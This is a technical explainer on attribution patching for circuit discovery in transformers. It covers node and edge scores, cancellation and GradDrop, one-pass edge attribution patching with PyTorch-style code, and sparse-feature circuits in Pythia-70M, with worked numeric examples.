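The exact effects of $u$'s three outgoing edges add up to −0.75, but patching $u$ itself changes the metric by −1.75. The missing −1 comes from the term $(u+m)^2$ in the formula for $v$. Patching $u \to v$ alone lowers the value of $u + m$ in that formula by 1, and patching $u \to m$ alone raises it by 0.5. Patching $u$ makes both changes at once, and squaring their sum produces a cross term, $2 \times (-1) \times 0.5 = -1$, that neither change produces alone.

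Such an extra term is an interaction. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives its general form to second order. If two patches change two activations by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, their joint effect is roughly the sum of their separate effects plus $\delta_1^\top H_{12}\,\delta_2$, where $H_{12}$ contains the mixed second derivatives of the metric. In the example, the two activations are the values of $u$ and $m$ that $v$ receives, and the mixed derivative is 2. First-order scores contain no second derivatives, so they add up exactly even when the effects they estimate don't.

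Interactions also complicate the split between direct and indirect effects. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) computes a component's indirect effect by subtracting its direct effect from its total effect, so the two sum to the total by definition. For $u$, this gives −1.75 − (−1) = −0.75, the same effect that patching $u \to v$ and $u \to m$ together would have. Patching them separately and adding the results gives +0.25, which has the opposite sign.

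The table also shows that an edge score involves one more approximation than a node score. Node $m$'s only input is $u$, so patching either $m$ or the edge $u \to m$ has an exact effect of +2.25. The node score of +2 uses the recorded rise in $m$ of 0.5. The edge score of +4 instead uses a rise of 1, predicted from the slope of $m$. For the same reason, the scores of the edges into a node need not add up to its node score. The scores of the edges into $v$ sum to −1.5, while the node score of $v$ is −1.25.

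### Cancellation

Node $u$ has a score of 0, although patching it lowers the metric from 1.75 to 0. A researcher who used node scores to choose which components to examine would miss $u$.

A node score near zero is correct if the exact effects along different routes cancel, because patching the node then changes little. The score can mislead when the effects cancel only in part. Suppose a node has a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of +9, for a total of −1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is −0.01, a hundredth of the true size. Kramár and colleagues describe this mechanism as one of two common causes of false negatives, which are important nodes that the node score ranks too low. The other is a gradient close to zero at the clean input.

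Effects can also cancel across prompts, when a node raises the metric on some and lowers it on others. Taking the absolute value of the effect on each prompt pair before averaging prevents this, but the effects of different paths can still cancel within a pair.

### GradDrop

To break up cancellation within a prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues proposed GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. Each pass gives a node score without the paths through one layer:

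$$\hat I_{\text{drop }\ell}(u) = \sum_{s \in S,\ \ell \notin s} \hat I_s(u)$$

The final score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates, divided by the number of layers minus one, because the pass that drops the node's own layer always gives zero.

If $u$, $m$ and $v$ each form a layer, dropping $m$ leaves paths scoring −1 and −3, which sum to an estimate of −4. Dropping $v$ leaves −1 and +1, which still cancel, and dropping $u$'s layer gives 0. The GradDrop score is therefore $(0 + 4 + 0)/2 = 2$, whereas the ordinary node score was 0. The true effect has magnitude 1.75, but the close match is a coincidence. GradDrop is meant to keep an important node from scoring zero when its paths cancel, and it discards the sign of the effect to do so.

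Kramár and colleagues looked for evidence of cancellation in real models by examining individual MLP neurons in Pythia-12B on a prompt pair that asks for the country of Barcelona or Beijing. They divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. For the most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among nodes that have a direct effect, and 0 among all nodes.

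A ratio of 5.35 means that the other routes must offset most of the direct effect, so the first two neurons fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect routes, which this ratio cannot detect. The ratio also misses the cancellation at node $u$ in the example, where it is only 0.57, below the median, even though the node's score cancels completely. Three neurons on one prompt pair show that cancellation occurs, but not how often. The same study found that cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many pairs.

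Scoring edges separately prevents cancellation between the edges that leave $u$, but the paths after $v$ can still cancel in the gradient at $v$. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their recommended procedure for edges. They argue that a researcher can find such cancellation by looking at the edges out of $v$, so GradDrop adds less but still takes substantial computation. It can multiply the work of combining pairs of nodes by up to $(L+1)/2$ for a model with $L$ layers, or 6.5 for GPT-2 small. Their argument assumes that someone inspects the edges out of $v$, but a procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring edges may discard $u \to v$ before anyone does.

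### Whether a component matters, and which recipient uses it

A node score helps a researcher judge whether a component matters to the model's output, while an edge score helps identify which later component uses what that component writes. High scores for two nodes are no evidence that they are directly connected.

In the names task, for example, Nanda describes how duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then carry this information to the final token, where the copying heads use it to avoid "John". A duplicate-token head and the query of a copying head can both have high node scores, because patching either disrupts the same computation. But the duplicate-token head writes its result at the second "John", and the copying head's query at the final token reads the stream only at the final token. If each position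 is a separate node, no edge connects the two. If a node covers all positions, the edge exists, but the signal reaches only the query at the second "John". That query affects what the copying head writes there, and a later head would have to carry the change to the final token. The edge score is therefore likely to be near zero, while the edges through the heads in layers 7 and 8 score high.

An edge score can also be near zero when both nodes act at the same position. If $v$ barely reads the direction in which $u$ writes, the direct Jacobian maps the change in $u$ to almost nothing, even when that change and the gradient at $v$ are both large.

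Conversely, node $u$ in the example has a node score of 0 but edge scores of −1, −3 and +4. If we screened nodes by their scores first and then scored only the edges between the remaining nodes, we would lose all three edges.

Accuracy on one kind of score does not guarantee accuracy on the other. Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM, a modified gradient method aimed at edge-level faithfulness, estimates the effects of whole components. It did significantly worse than the ordinary node score on 12 of 13 tasks. Benchmarks such as *MIB* (2025) therefore define separate node-level and edge-level versions of attribution patching.

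## Scoring every connection with one backward pass

The earlier edge-score function runs one backward pass per edge, or 32,491 for GPT-2 small. Syed and colleagues score all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. They store every node's output on the clean and corrupted runs, and the metric's gradient at every node's input on the clean run. Each edge score is then a dot product of two stored vectors.

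### The algorithm

```python
# B prompt pairs, T tokens, D numbers per position in the residual stream
# U upstream outputs, V downstream inputs
# GPT-2 small: U = 157, V = 445, D = 768

out_corr          = forward(corrupted)        # [U, B, T, D]
out_clean, metric = forward(clean)            # [U, B, T, D] and [B]
grad_in           = backward(metric.sum())    # [V, B, T, D]

change = out_corr - out_clean                 # [U, B, T, D]
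scores = einsum("ubtd,vbtd->buv", change, grad_in)   # [B, U, V]
scores = scores * is_edge                     # [U, V], 1 for an edge, else 0
```

The 157 upstream outputs come from the token embedding, the 144 heads and the 12 MLPs. A head's output here means the vector it adds to the residual stream, after its output matrix. The 445 downstream inputs are the query, key and value inputs of each head, the input of each MLP, and the input to the final step that computes the logits. The `einsum` line takes the dot product for all 69,865 combinations, and `is_edge` keeps the 32,491 edges, where the upstream node comes before the downstream one.

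The backward pass starts from the sum of the metric over the batch. A prompt's activations affect only that prompt's metric, so the gradients of different prompts stay separate, and `scores` has one entry per prompt pair for each edge.

Syed and colleagues then average the scores over the prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$ as the circuit. They call the scoring and selection together edge attribution patching.

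### Why it needs no explicit stop-gradient

Let $x_v$ be the input to node $v$. In a transformer like GPT-2 this input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes:

$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} u$$

Along the direct route, a change in $u$ therefore changes $x_v$ by exactly the same amount, so the Jacobian from $u$ to $x_v$ is the identity matrix. The first two factors of the edge score then merge into one:

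$$\nabla_v \mathcal{L}\; J_{u \to v} = \nabla_v \mathcal{L}\;\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_v}\, I = \nabla_{x_v}\mathcal{L}$$

The result is the gradient at $v$'s input, which ordinary backpropagation computes anyway. It doesn't depend on $u$, so the same gradient applies to every edge into $v$. Syed and colleagues make the argument in an appendix, using the edge from the first head in layer 0 to the query input of the first head in layer 1. They treat the signal on the edge as a separate variable. This signal is one term in the sum that forms the query input, so the derivative of the metric with respect to it equals the derivative with respect to the whole sum.

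As with Nanda's copy of the residual stream, the calculation never differentiates through the intermediate nodes, so a stop-gradient would have no effect. The intermediate nodes affect the score only through their clean values, which are part of the $x_v$ at which the backward pass evaluates the gradient.

In the three-node example, one backward pass gives a gradient of −4 at the input of $m$, 3 at the input of $v$ and 1 at the metric's own input. Multiplying each by the change in each earlier output gives all six edge scores:

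| Upstream node (change in output) | Into $m$ (gradient −4) | Into $v$ (gradient 3) | Into $\mathcal{L}$ (gradient 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $u$ (−1) | +4 | −3 | −1 |
| $m$ (+0.5) | | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| $v$ (−1.25) | | | −1.25 |

These match the scores in the previous section. Adding a stop-gradient on $m$ to this backward pass would wrongly give the edge $u \to m$ a score of 0 instead of +4, because $m$ is the receiving end of that edge as well as an intermediate for $u \to v$. Almost every node in a transformer has both roles, so a single backward pass that scores every edge can't stop the gradient at any of them.

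The code needs a separate tensor for each downstream input. Most transformer code stores the stream as one tensor, which several components read and which also continues to the next layer. The gradient at that shared tensor covers all of these uses, so in the example it is 4 instead of 3 and again gives $u \to v$ a score of −4. In PyTorch, `x_v = r.clone()` makes a copy for only $v$ to read, and `x_v.retain_grad()` keeps the copy's gradient, which is the 3 that the edge score requires.

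### When the shortcut fails

The dot product is correct only if $u$'s output reaches $v$'s input unchanged. Wang and colleagues' definition of a direct path between heads includes routes through MLPs, which change that output. Under their definition, computing the score requires a backward pass from the receiving head, with stop-gradients on the heads in between.

The same happens when the residual stream supplies the nodes, as in the graphs of Marks and colleagues. The stream after a layer depends on the stream before it through the addition and through the layer's attention heads and MLP. If those components are nodes too, an ordinary derivative between the two stream nodes includes the indirect routes through them, and the calculation has to remove those routes.

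The shortcut also doesn't work in some architectures. The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, a 2018 Google model, normalise the stream after each addition, so every later normalisation rescales $u$'s contribution before $v$ reads it. The direct route then runs through a series of normalisations, and differentiating along it requires a stop-gradient on what each intervening component adds. GPT-2 and most later language models normalise only the copy that a component reads, so the stream itself remains a plain sum. Mamba has no attention heads, but its layers also add their outputs to a residual stream, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies edge attribution patching to it.

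Edges inside an attention head are scored differently when queries, keys and values are separate nodes, as in the graph of Kramár and colleagues, because the attention calculation does not combine the three by adding them. A query at one position influences only its own head's output at that position, so the edge from the query to that output has the same score as the query node. A key or value can influence the head's output at several later positions, so its node score has to be split among the edges to those outputs.

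### Inputs, positions and prompts

If the code gives each head a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs, the gradient at that input is the sum of the three gradients. An edge that scores +2 into the query and −2 into the value then scores 0. Separate inputs avoid this cancellation and also indicate whether the upstream node affects where the head attends or what it copies.

The gradient must be taken just before the normalisation at the start of each component, because that is where the upstream outputs are added together. If the normalisation divides the stream by 10, the gradient just after it is about ten times as large as the gradient just before it, and any score computed from the later gradient is too large by the same factor. The divisor varies between layers and token positions, so a gradient taken at the wrong point changes the ranking of the edges as well as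 the size of their scores.

A component reads the stream only at its own token position, so the dot product pairs each position with itself. The pseudocode sums the results over positions to estimate the effect of patching the edge at all positions at once. Keeping a separate score for each position requires no extra multiplications and prevents opposite effects at different positions from cancelling. On a 15-token prompt, this gives 487,365 scores instead of 32,491.

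Subtracting activations position by position makes sense only if the two prompts have the same number of tokens and corresponding words are in the same positions. If a name in the corrupted prompt takes two tokens instead of one, the subtraction compares unrelated words at every later position. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say that building such pairs from ordinary datasets is the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

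Implementations also differ in how they average over prompts. Syed and colleagues define an edge's score as an absolute value and average it over prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues interpret this as taking the absolute value before averaging, and they do the same for nodes. But *Edge attribution patching*, a documentation page for the open-source library auto_circuit, describes an exact replication of the original code. This replication adds up signed scores over prompts and positions and uses the absolute value only to rank the totals.

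The two procedures can rank edges in a different order. If one edge scores +0.4 on half the prompts and −0.4 on the other half, and another scores +0.1 on all of them, the signed averages are 0 and 0.1, while the absolute averages are 0.4 and 0.1. Signed averaging is suited to finding edges that push the output in a consistent direction. Absolute averaging keeps edges whose effect depends on the prompt, but it also gives a positive score to an edge whose score only fluctuates around zero.

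The sign of a score is a matter of convention. Seth and colleagues subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, which reverses every score relative to the formula used here. The code in auto_circuit subtracts in the same order as this formula but starts the backward pass from the negative of the logit difference, which also reverses every score. Neither choice affects a ranking by absolute value, but readers need to check the code to know whether an edge supports or opposes the right answer.

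### The score as the slope of a switch

There is another way to get the same numbers. Give every edge a switch $\alpha_{uv}$ that mixes the clean and corrupted signals:

$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \big[\,u + \alpha_{uv}\,(u_{\text{corr}} - u)\,\big]$$

With all switches at 0, the model runs normally on the clean input. Setting one switch to 1 and leaving the rest at 0 replaces the signal on that edge alone, and the change in the metric is the exact edge effect. The derivative with respect to the switch, by the chain rule, is

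$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{uv}}\bigg|_{\alpha = 0} = \nabla_{x_v}\mathcal{L} \cdot (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}) = \hat I(u \to v),$$

which is the edge score. A programmer can therefore define the switches as parameters of the model, run one ordinary backward pass and read off a gradient for each switch.

For the edge $u \to v$ in the three-node example, $\alpha$ is the fraction $t$ from the earlier calculation, where the exact effect was $-3t + t^2$. The edge score of −3 is the slope of that curve at $t = 0$, and the exact edge effect of −2 is its value at $t = 1$. The approximation error is the gap at $t = 1$ between the curve and its tangent line from $t = 0$.

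auto_circuit includes both implementations, with a test that their scores are identical. The version that stores activations and gradients explicitly is much slower there, so the developers keep it only to check the version with switches. The switches are also useful at other settings. auto_circuit's *mask gradient*, the documentation for the faster version, describes an option that averages the slope over several points between 0 and 1 instead of using only the slope at 0. The Mamba study took its gradients from a forward pass that patched every edge, which corresponds to setting all switches to 1.

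### What it costs

For 200 prompt pairs, the method needs 400 forward and 200 backward passes, regardless of the number of edges. Measuring the exact effects on GPT-2 small takes about 6.5 million forward passes for the same prompts. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the gradient method needs about one eight-thousandth of the model computation that exact measurement needs.

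The dot products are extra, and their number grows with the square of the number of nodes. In a model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and a residual stream of width $D$, Kramár and colleagues' cost table implies about

$$D \cdot \frac{L(L-1)}{2} \cdot \big(3H^2 + 4H + 1\big)$$

multiplications per token if each MLP is one node. The last bracket counts the edges between two layers, and $3H^2$ of them run from heads to the queries, keys and values of later heads. The formula leaves out the few edges within a layer and those that involve the embedding or the logits. With them, GPT-2 small needs about 25 million multiplications per token, a fifth of the roughly 124 million in one forward pass.

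The dot products take up a larger share of the compute in larger models. Kramár and colleagues write that in Pythia-2.8B they already take more compute than the passes that supply the vectors. This claim rests on a general formula that counts every pair of nodes in different layers, including pairs that no edge connects, such as two queries. The formula above gives 4.1 billion multiplications per token for that model, which is more than one forward pass (about 2.6 billion) but less than half the compute of two forward passes and a backward pass. For a 70-billion-parameter model with Chinchilla's dimensions (80 layers, 64 heads and a width of 8,192), the dot products take about as much compute as five forward passes, which is still little for scoring 40 million edges.

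When the nodes are individual neurons, the dot products take most of the computation. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, which gives about 623 million edges between neurons in different layers. Scoring one edge takes 768 multiplications, so scoring them all takes about as much computation per token as 4,000 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues point out that the same weight matrices connect two neurons at every token position. A researcher who treats the normalisation factor as a constant can multiply these matrices together once, after which each edge needs only one multiplication per token. For GPT-2 small, the combined matrices hold 11 times as many numbers as the MLP weights, so Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find only the largest scores instead of storing all of them.

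More accurate versions also require more computation. Kramár and colleagues propose recalculating the attention weights exactly for edges into queries and keys, where gradient-based estimates can be inaccurate. In GPT-2 small, this multiplies the computation for those edges by 8 on a 15-token prompt and by about 107 on a 1,024-token prompt.

### Recovering known circuits in 2023

Syed and colleagues tested whether the method could find the edges of circuits that earlier researchers had described, treating those edges as the ground truth. They used three tasks: the names task and the year-range task (known as greater-than) on GPT-2 small, and completing Python documentation (docstring) on a four-layer model without MLPs.

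For every possible $k$, they kept the $k$ edges with the highest absolute scores. They then plotted the share of ground-truth edges kept against the share of all other edges kept. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. They drew the same curve for ACDC, using both the task's own metric and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Task | Model | Largest area under the curve |
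|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | Edge attribution patching |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Edge attribution patching |
| Docstring | Four-layer, attention only | ACDC with the divergence |

Edge attribution patching cannot use the divergence as its metric. The divergence is zero when nothing has been patched and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum on the clean run. The gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used metrics such as the logit difference.

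The scores on the names task also fit what Wang and colleagues found by hand. Scores for edges in the published circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for the other edges. Edges from the copying heads had a mean score of −0.09, and edges from the heads that oppose the right answer, which ACDC tended to miss, had a mean of +0.31. Scores for edges from heads earlier in the circuit, such as the duplicate-token heads, were centred on zero.

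Syed and colleagues were surprised that an approximation to patching beat ACDC, which actually patches each edge it tests. But ACDC tests most edges in a partly corrupted model, so its results are not an upper limit on what the approximation can achieve. Syed and colleagues recommend combining the two methods by selecting edges by score first, then running ACDC on those that remain. On the docstring task, this recovered the circuit better than edge scores alone.

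Agreement with a human-found circuit is weak evidence that the scores are right. Only six edges outside the published names circuit scored beyond ±0.25. They may be errors of the method or real connections that Wang and colleagues missed, but they count as errors in this test either way. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that human-found circuits are imperfect and that the test is impossible for tasks nobody has yet explained. The published circuits also depend on how researchers defined a connection. Wang and colleagues let signals between heads pass through MLPs, so converting their circuit into a list of direct edges requires choices that their experiments did not settle.

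The area under the curve can also make the circuit a researcher would get seem better than it is. On a graph of 32,000 edges, keeping 1% of the irrelevant ones adds about 320 wrong edges, while ACDC's whole circuit for the greater-than task had 68 edges. The scores can rank edges well without accurately estimating their effects. On the docstring task, they correlated only weakly with the exact effects.

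David Bau defends the general approach in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a Bau Lab course page. He thinks ACDC's main contribution is the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and judge the algorithms against ground-truth circuits, and that this idea has "held up reasonably well". The comparison supports using edge scores to narrow a search, since on two of the three tasks they did better than a method that needs far more computation, but it gives much less reason to trust the score of any single edge.

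## Connections between sparse features

A high edge score between two attention heads shows that one head's output affects the other, but not what information that output carries. A head writes a vector of hundreds of numbers and can serve unrelated functions on different inputs. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse features as nodes. These are much smaller than heads, and a person can often label one in a few words, such as "plural noun". The definition of an edge stays the same, but the one-pass shortcut no longer works.

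### Splitting an activation into features and an error

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a sparse feature, and most features are inactive on any given input. For an activation $x$, such as the output of one MLP at one token position,

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon, \qquad f_i = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big).$$

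Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $e_i$ is the direction it reads. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ and $c_i$ are learned constants. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is what the dictionary does not capture.

Marks and colleagues trained 19 such dictionaries for Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. One covers the token embeddings, and the others cover each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, for a total of 622,592 per token position. Their tables imply that about 1,860 of these are active on average, and that the errors contain between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the component.

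They keep the error as a node of its own. The sum then equals $x$ exactly, so inserting it into the forward pass doesn't change the model's output, but the software can now compute a gradient for each feature and for the error. By the chain rule, these are $\nabla_{f_i}\mathcal{L} = \nabla_x\mathcal{L}\cdot d_i$ and $\nabla_\varepsilon\mathcal{L} = \nabla_x\mathcal{L}$. Multiplying each by the change between the two prompts and adding up gives

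$$\sum_i (\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\cdot d_i)\,\Delta f_i + \nabla_x\mathcal{L}\cdot\Delta\varepsilon = \nabla_x\mathcal{L}\cdot\Delta x,$$

which is the node score of the whole component. The split therefore divides the component's score among its features and its error without losing any of it. A feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, which eliminates most of the 622,592 immediately.

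### Why these edges need a derivative of their own

In the graph of heads and MLPs, each component's calculation happens inside a node, and the edges are plain additions. When the nodes are features, much of the calculation happens in the edges. For example, the edge from a residual-stream feature $u$ in an MLP's input to a feature $v$ of that MLP's output includes the normalisation, the MLP's weights and nonlinearity, and the encoder that computes $v$.

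The metric's gradient at the MLP's input adds up the effects through all 32,768 output features and the error, so it cannot isolate this edge. The edge score therefore needs the slope of $v$ with respect to $u$ as its middle factor. For two features, all three factors are single numbers. A backward pass that starts at $v$ gives the slope with respect to every upstream node at once, so the method needs roughly one pass per downstream feature. Even at a single token position, one residual dictionary and one MLP dictionary have over a billion possible pairs of features. Marks and colleagues therefore score the nodes first, discard those below a threshold, and score edges only between the remaining nodes. They then use a second threshold to remove the weak edges.

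Screening nodes first would remove node $u$ of the three-node example because its node score is 0, even though its edge scores are large. Marks and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the slope over ten points between the corrupted and clean values of each node. This gives $u$ a score of −1.90, close to the exact effect of −1.75, so $u$ would probably be kept.

Their edge formula has no such average and uses only the slopes at the clean input. A ReLU is flat while its feature is off, so a feature that is off on the clean prompt and on in the corrupted one can pass the node threshold while every edge into it scores zero. This can happen to a feature that responds only to singular subjects when the clean prompt has a plural subject. Swapping the two prompts would reveal its incoming edges.

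### Subtracting the indirect routes

The first version of the paper, from 2024, uses two formulas. A Pythia layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel, so an edge from the stream into an attention or MLP feature has no intermediate nodes, and neither does an edge from one of those features to the stream after the layer. For these edges, Marks and colleagues use the product of the three factors without correction.

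An edge from a feature $u$ in the stream before the layer to a feature $v$ in the stream after it is harder to measure. The derivative of $v$ with respect to $u$ includes effects through the addition, the attention heads and the MLP. The second formula removes the effects through the attention heads and the MLP as described earlier, by subtracting one product of Jacobians for each intermediate node.

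The subtraction has to include every feature of the attention and MLP outputs and both error terms, even those below the node threshold, because together they make up the full outputs of the two components. If the code leaves some out, their effects remain in the score of the direct edge.

The complete subtraction leaves something simple. The stream after the layer is the stream before it plus terms that now count as constants, so the direct slope is

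$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\text{direct}} = e_v \cdot d_u$$

if $v$ is active, and zero otherwise. It compares the direction that $u$ writes with the direction that $v$ reads. The prompt affects it only by determining whether $v$ is active. A strong edge of this kind therefore often means that two dictionaries have learned similar directions and that the stream has carried the same information past a layer. The slope from an attention or MLP feature to the stream after the layer has the same form. Only edges into attention and MLP features involve what the layer itself computes.

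### Routes with two intermediate nodes

Subtraction and a stop-gradient agree in the three-node example, but not when one intermediate node feeds another. To see how large the error is, suppose $u$ can reach $v$ directly, through $m_1$, through $m_2$, or through $m_1$ and then $m_2$, and give each connection a direct slope:

| Connection | Slope |
|---|:---:|
| $u \to v$ | $p$ |
| $u \to m_1$ | $a$ |
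| $m_1 \to m_2$ | $b$ |
| $m_2 \to v$ | $c$ |
| $m_1 \to v$ | $q$ |
| $u \to m_2$ | $r$ |

The full derivative adds up the four routes:

$$\frac{dv}{du} = p + aq + rc + abc$$

The Jacobians in the subtraction are ordinary derivatives, so they include indirect routes of their own. The derivative of $v$ with respect to $m_1$ is $q + bc$, and that of $m_2$ with respect to $u$ is $r + ab$. The sum to subtract is therefore

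$$a\,(q + bc) + (r + ab)\,c = aq + rc + 2abc,$$

which leaves $p - abc$ instead of $p$. If all six slopes are 1, the formula gives 0 for a connection whose slope is 1.

In general, the full derivative includes each route once, while the sum includes it once for every intermediate node along it. Subtracting the sum therefore gives a route through $k$ intermediates a weight of $1 - k$. The direct route correctly keeps its weight of 1, and routes through one intermediate correctly disappear, but a route through two gets a weight of −1 instead of 0. Subtraction still works if one of the two Jacobians in each product covers only the direct connection. Replacing $q + bc$ with $q$ makes the sum $aq + rc + abc$, and subtracting this leaves exactly $p$.

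In Pythia's parallel layers, $b$ is zero, so the error disappears. In GPT-2, $b$ is generally not zero, so the second formula is wrong. The plain product is also wrong for two kinds of edge, because a feature in the stream before the layer reaches the MLP's features partly through attention, and an attention feature reaches the stream after the layer partly through the MLP.

In the 2025 conference version, Marks and colleagues drop the subtraction and use a single formula for every edge, the edge score with stop-gradients on all intermediate nodes. They give no reason for the change, but they also add experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model in which the MLP reads the attention output, so the old formula would have given wrong scores there.

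For Pythia, the stop-gradient and subtraction versions agree up to rounding error, but the stop-gradient is easier to use. A component's features and error add up to its output, so one stop-gradient on that output blocks the gradient through all of them, while subtraction needs the derivatives into and out of every intermediate node.

### A second stop-gradient, on the reconstruction error

The stop-gradients on intermediate nodes exclude indirect routes. When an autoencoder is inserted, another stop-gradient is required for both node and edge scores, for a different reason.

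Every feature has a gradient of zero if the autoencoder is inserted in the obvious way, which is to compute the reconstruction $\hat x$ from the features, set $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$, and replace $x$ with $\hat x + \varepsilon$. This gives the right value, but the sum doesn't change when a feature does, because raising $f_i$ by 1 adds $d_i$ to the reconstruction and subtracts $d_i$ from the error.

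Suppose $x$ is 5, with a reconstruction of 4 and an error of 1. If the reconstruction falls to 3, the recomputed error rises to 2, and the total is still 5. If the error stays at 1, the total falls to 4, which is the effect the feature score should measure. Marks and colleagues therefore apply a stop-gradient to the error:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + \operatorname{sg}(x - \hat x)$$

Holding the error constant gives the features the right gradients but makes the gradients of earlier nodes wrong. Since $x_{\text{new}}$ always equals $x$, its derivative with respect to $x$ should be the identity matrix. But the backward pass can now reach $x$ only through the autoencoder, which passes on only the changes that its dictionary captures. If each autoencoder passed on 80% of a small change, a gradient that crossed six of them would shrink to 26% of its correct size.

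The remedy is a pass-through gradient. During the backward pass, Marks and colleagues overwrite the gradient at $x$ with the gradient at $x_{\text{new}}$, as if the autoencoder were not there. The following PyTorch code has the same effect:

```python
f     = encode(x).detach().requires_grad_()          # features
x_hat = decode(f)                                    # reconstruction
error = (x - x_hat).detach().requires_grad_()        # error node
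x_new = x_hat + error + (x - x.detach())             # equals x
```

The last bracket is zero in the forward pass and has a slope of 1 in the backward pass, so it carries the full gradient to earlier nodes. The features and the error each receive their own gradients. To score an edge into a feature, the code has to differentiate `encode(x)`, because the detached copy `f` has no connection to earlier nodes.

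Marks and colleagues also describe a way to get node gradients without inserting anything. A researcher can run the unmodified model, take the ordinary gradient at $x$, and multiply it by each direction $d_i$. They did not use this method, but it is a good test of the code above because both methods should give identical results.

Error nodes also increase the computation needed to score edges. A feature is one number, so a single backward pass gives its slope with respect to everything upstream. The error in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers, and differentiating each would take 512 passes. The shortcut from the earlier edge-score function, which Marks and colleagues call a Jacobian-vector product, reduces this to two. The subtraction formula also needed this shortcut for errors that acted as intermediate nodes, whereas a stop-gradient requires no derivative for them.

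### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in English. In the most informative variant, a clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" even though the plural "managers" is closer. The corrupted prompt changes only whether the subject is singular or plural. The metric compares the model's probabilities for the two verb forms.

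With a node threshold of 0.1 and an edge threshold of 0.01, the circuit for this variant has 86 nodes. Marks and colleagues describe two pathways in it. In the first, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms in general. In the second, other features detect the boundaries of the clause, and attention carries the subject's number to the clause's last token, where the model predicts the verb. More than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars".

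To measure faithfulness, they set every node outside the circuit $C$ to its average value at that token position and compared the metric with two reference points:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}{\mathcal{L}(\text{full model}) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(\varnothing)$ is the metric when all nodes have their average values. The 86-node circuit scored 0.21, so it recovers about a fifth of what the full model adds to that baseline. Marks and colleagues tuned the threshold so that the circuit scored above 0.2 but was still small enough to label by hand. The test leaves out the first third of the circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. A 223-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B also scored 0.21.

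Circuits with more nodes recover more of the model's performance. On average over four sentence types, about 100 nodes were enough to recover more than half of Pythia's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500. This comparison favours the features, because some of the 100 nodes are error terms, and each of these is a whole vector rather than a single number. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely reduced the performance that the circuits recovered.

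Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and they trace circuits with gradients on the neurons directly. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because Marks and colleagues also counted individual coordinates of the residual stream and the attention output as neurons.

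### Testing the nodes is not testing the edges

The faithfulness score of 0.21 is evidence about the 86 nodes, not the edges between them. The test ablates nodes outside the circuit but leaves every connection between the remaining nodes intact, including those below the edge threshold, so the score would be the same whatever edges the published diagram showed. Testing the edges would require keeping all 86 nodes and replacing the signals on the omitted connections.

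Other evidence for the nodes is stronger. Ablating only a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's performance on the task. Marks and colleagues also compared the estimated effects of features and errors with exact patching on 30 sentences. The first-order scores were generally close, although they sometimes underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. The ten-point average was more accurate. Marks and colleagues report no such comparison for edges.

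In the most convincing experiment, Marks and colleagues used features to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses, with only male professors and female nurses in the training data. The classifier mostly learned gender. A person read the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. On balanced test data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect. This shows that the features affected the classifier as their labels suggested, but the repair did not use the edges between features.

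Later work on larger models has also focused on choosing nodes. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, places autoencoders only at intervals along the residual stream and learns an on/off switch for each feature. It reports that this finds circuits significantly better than applying a threshold to gradient scores.

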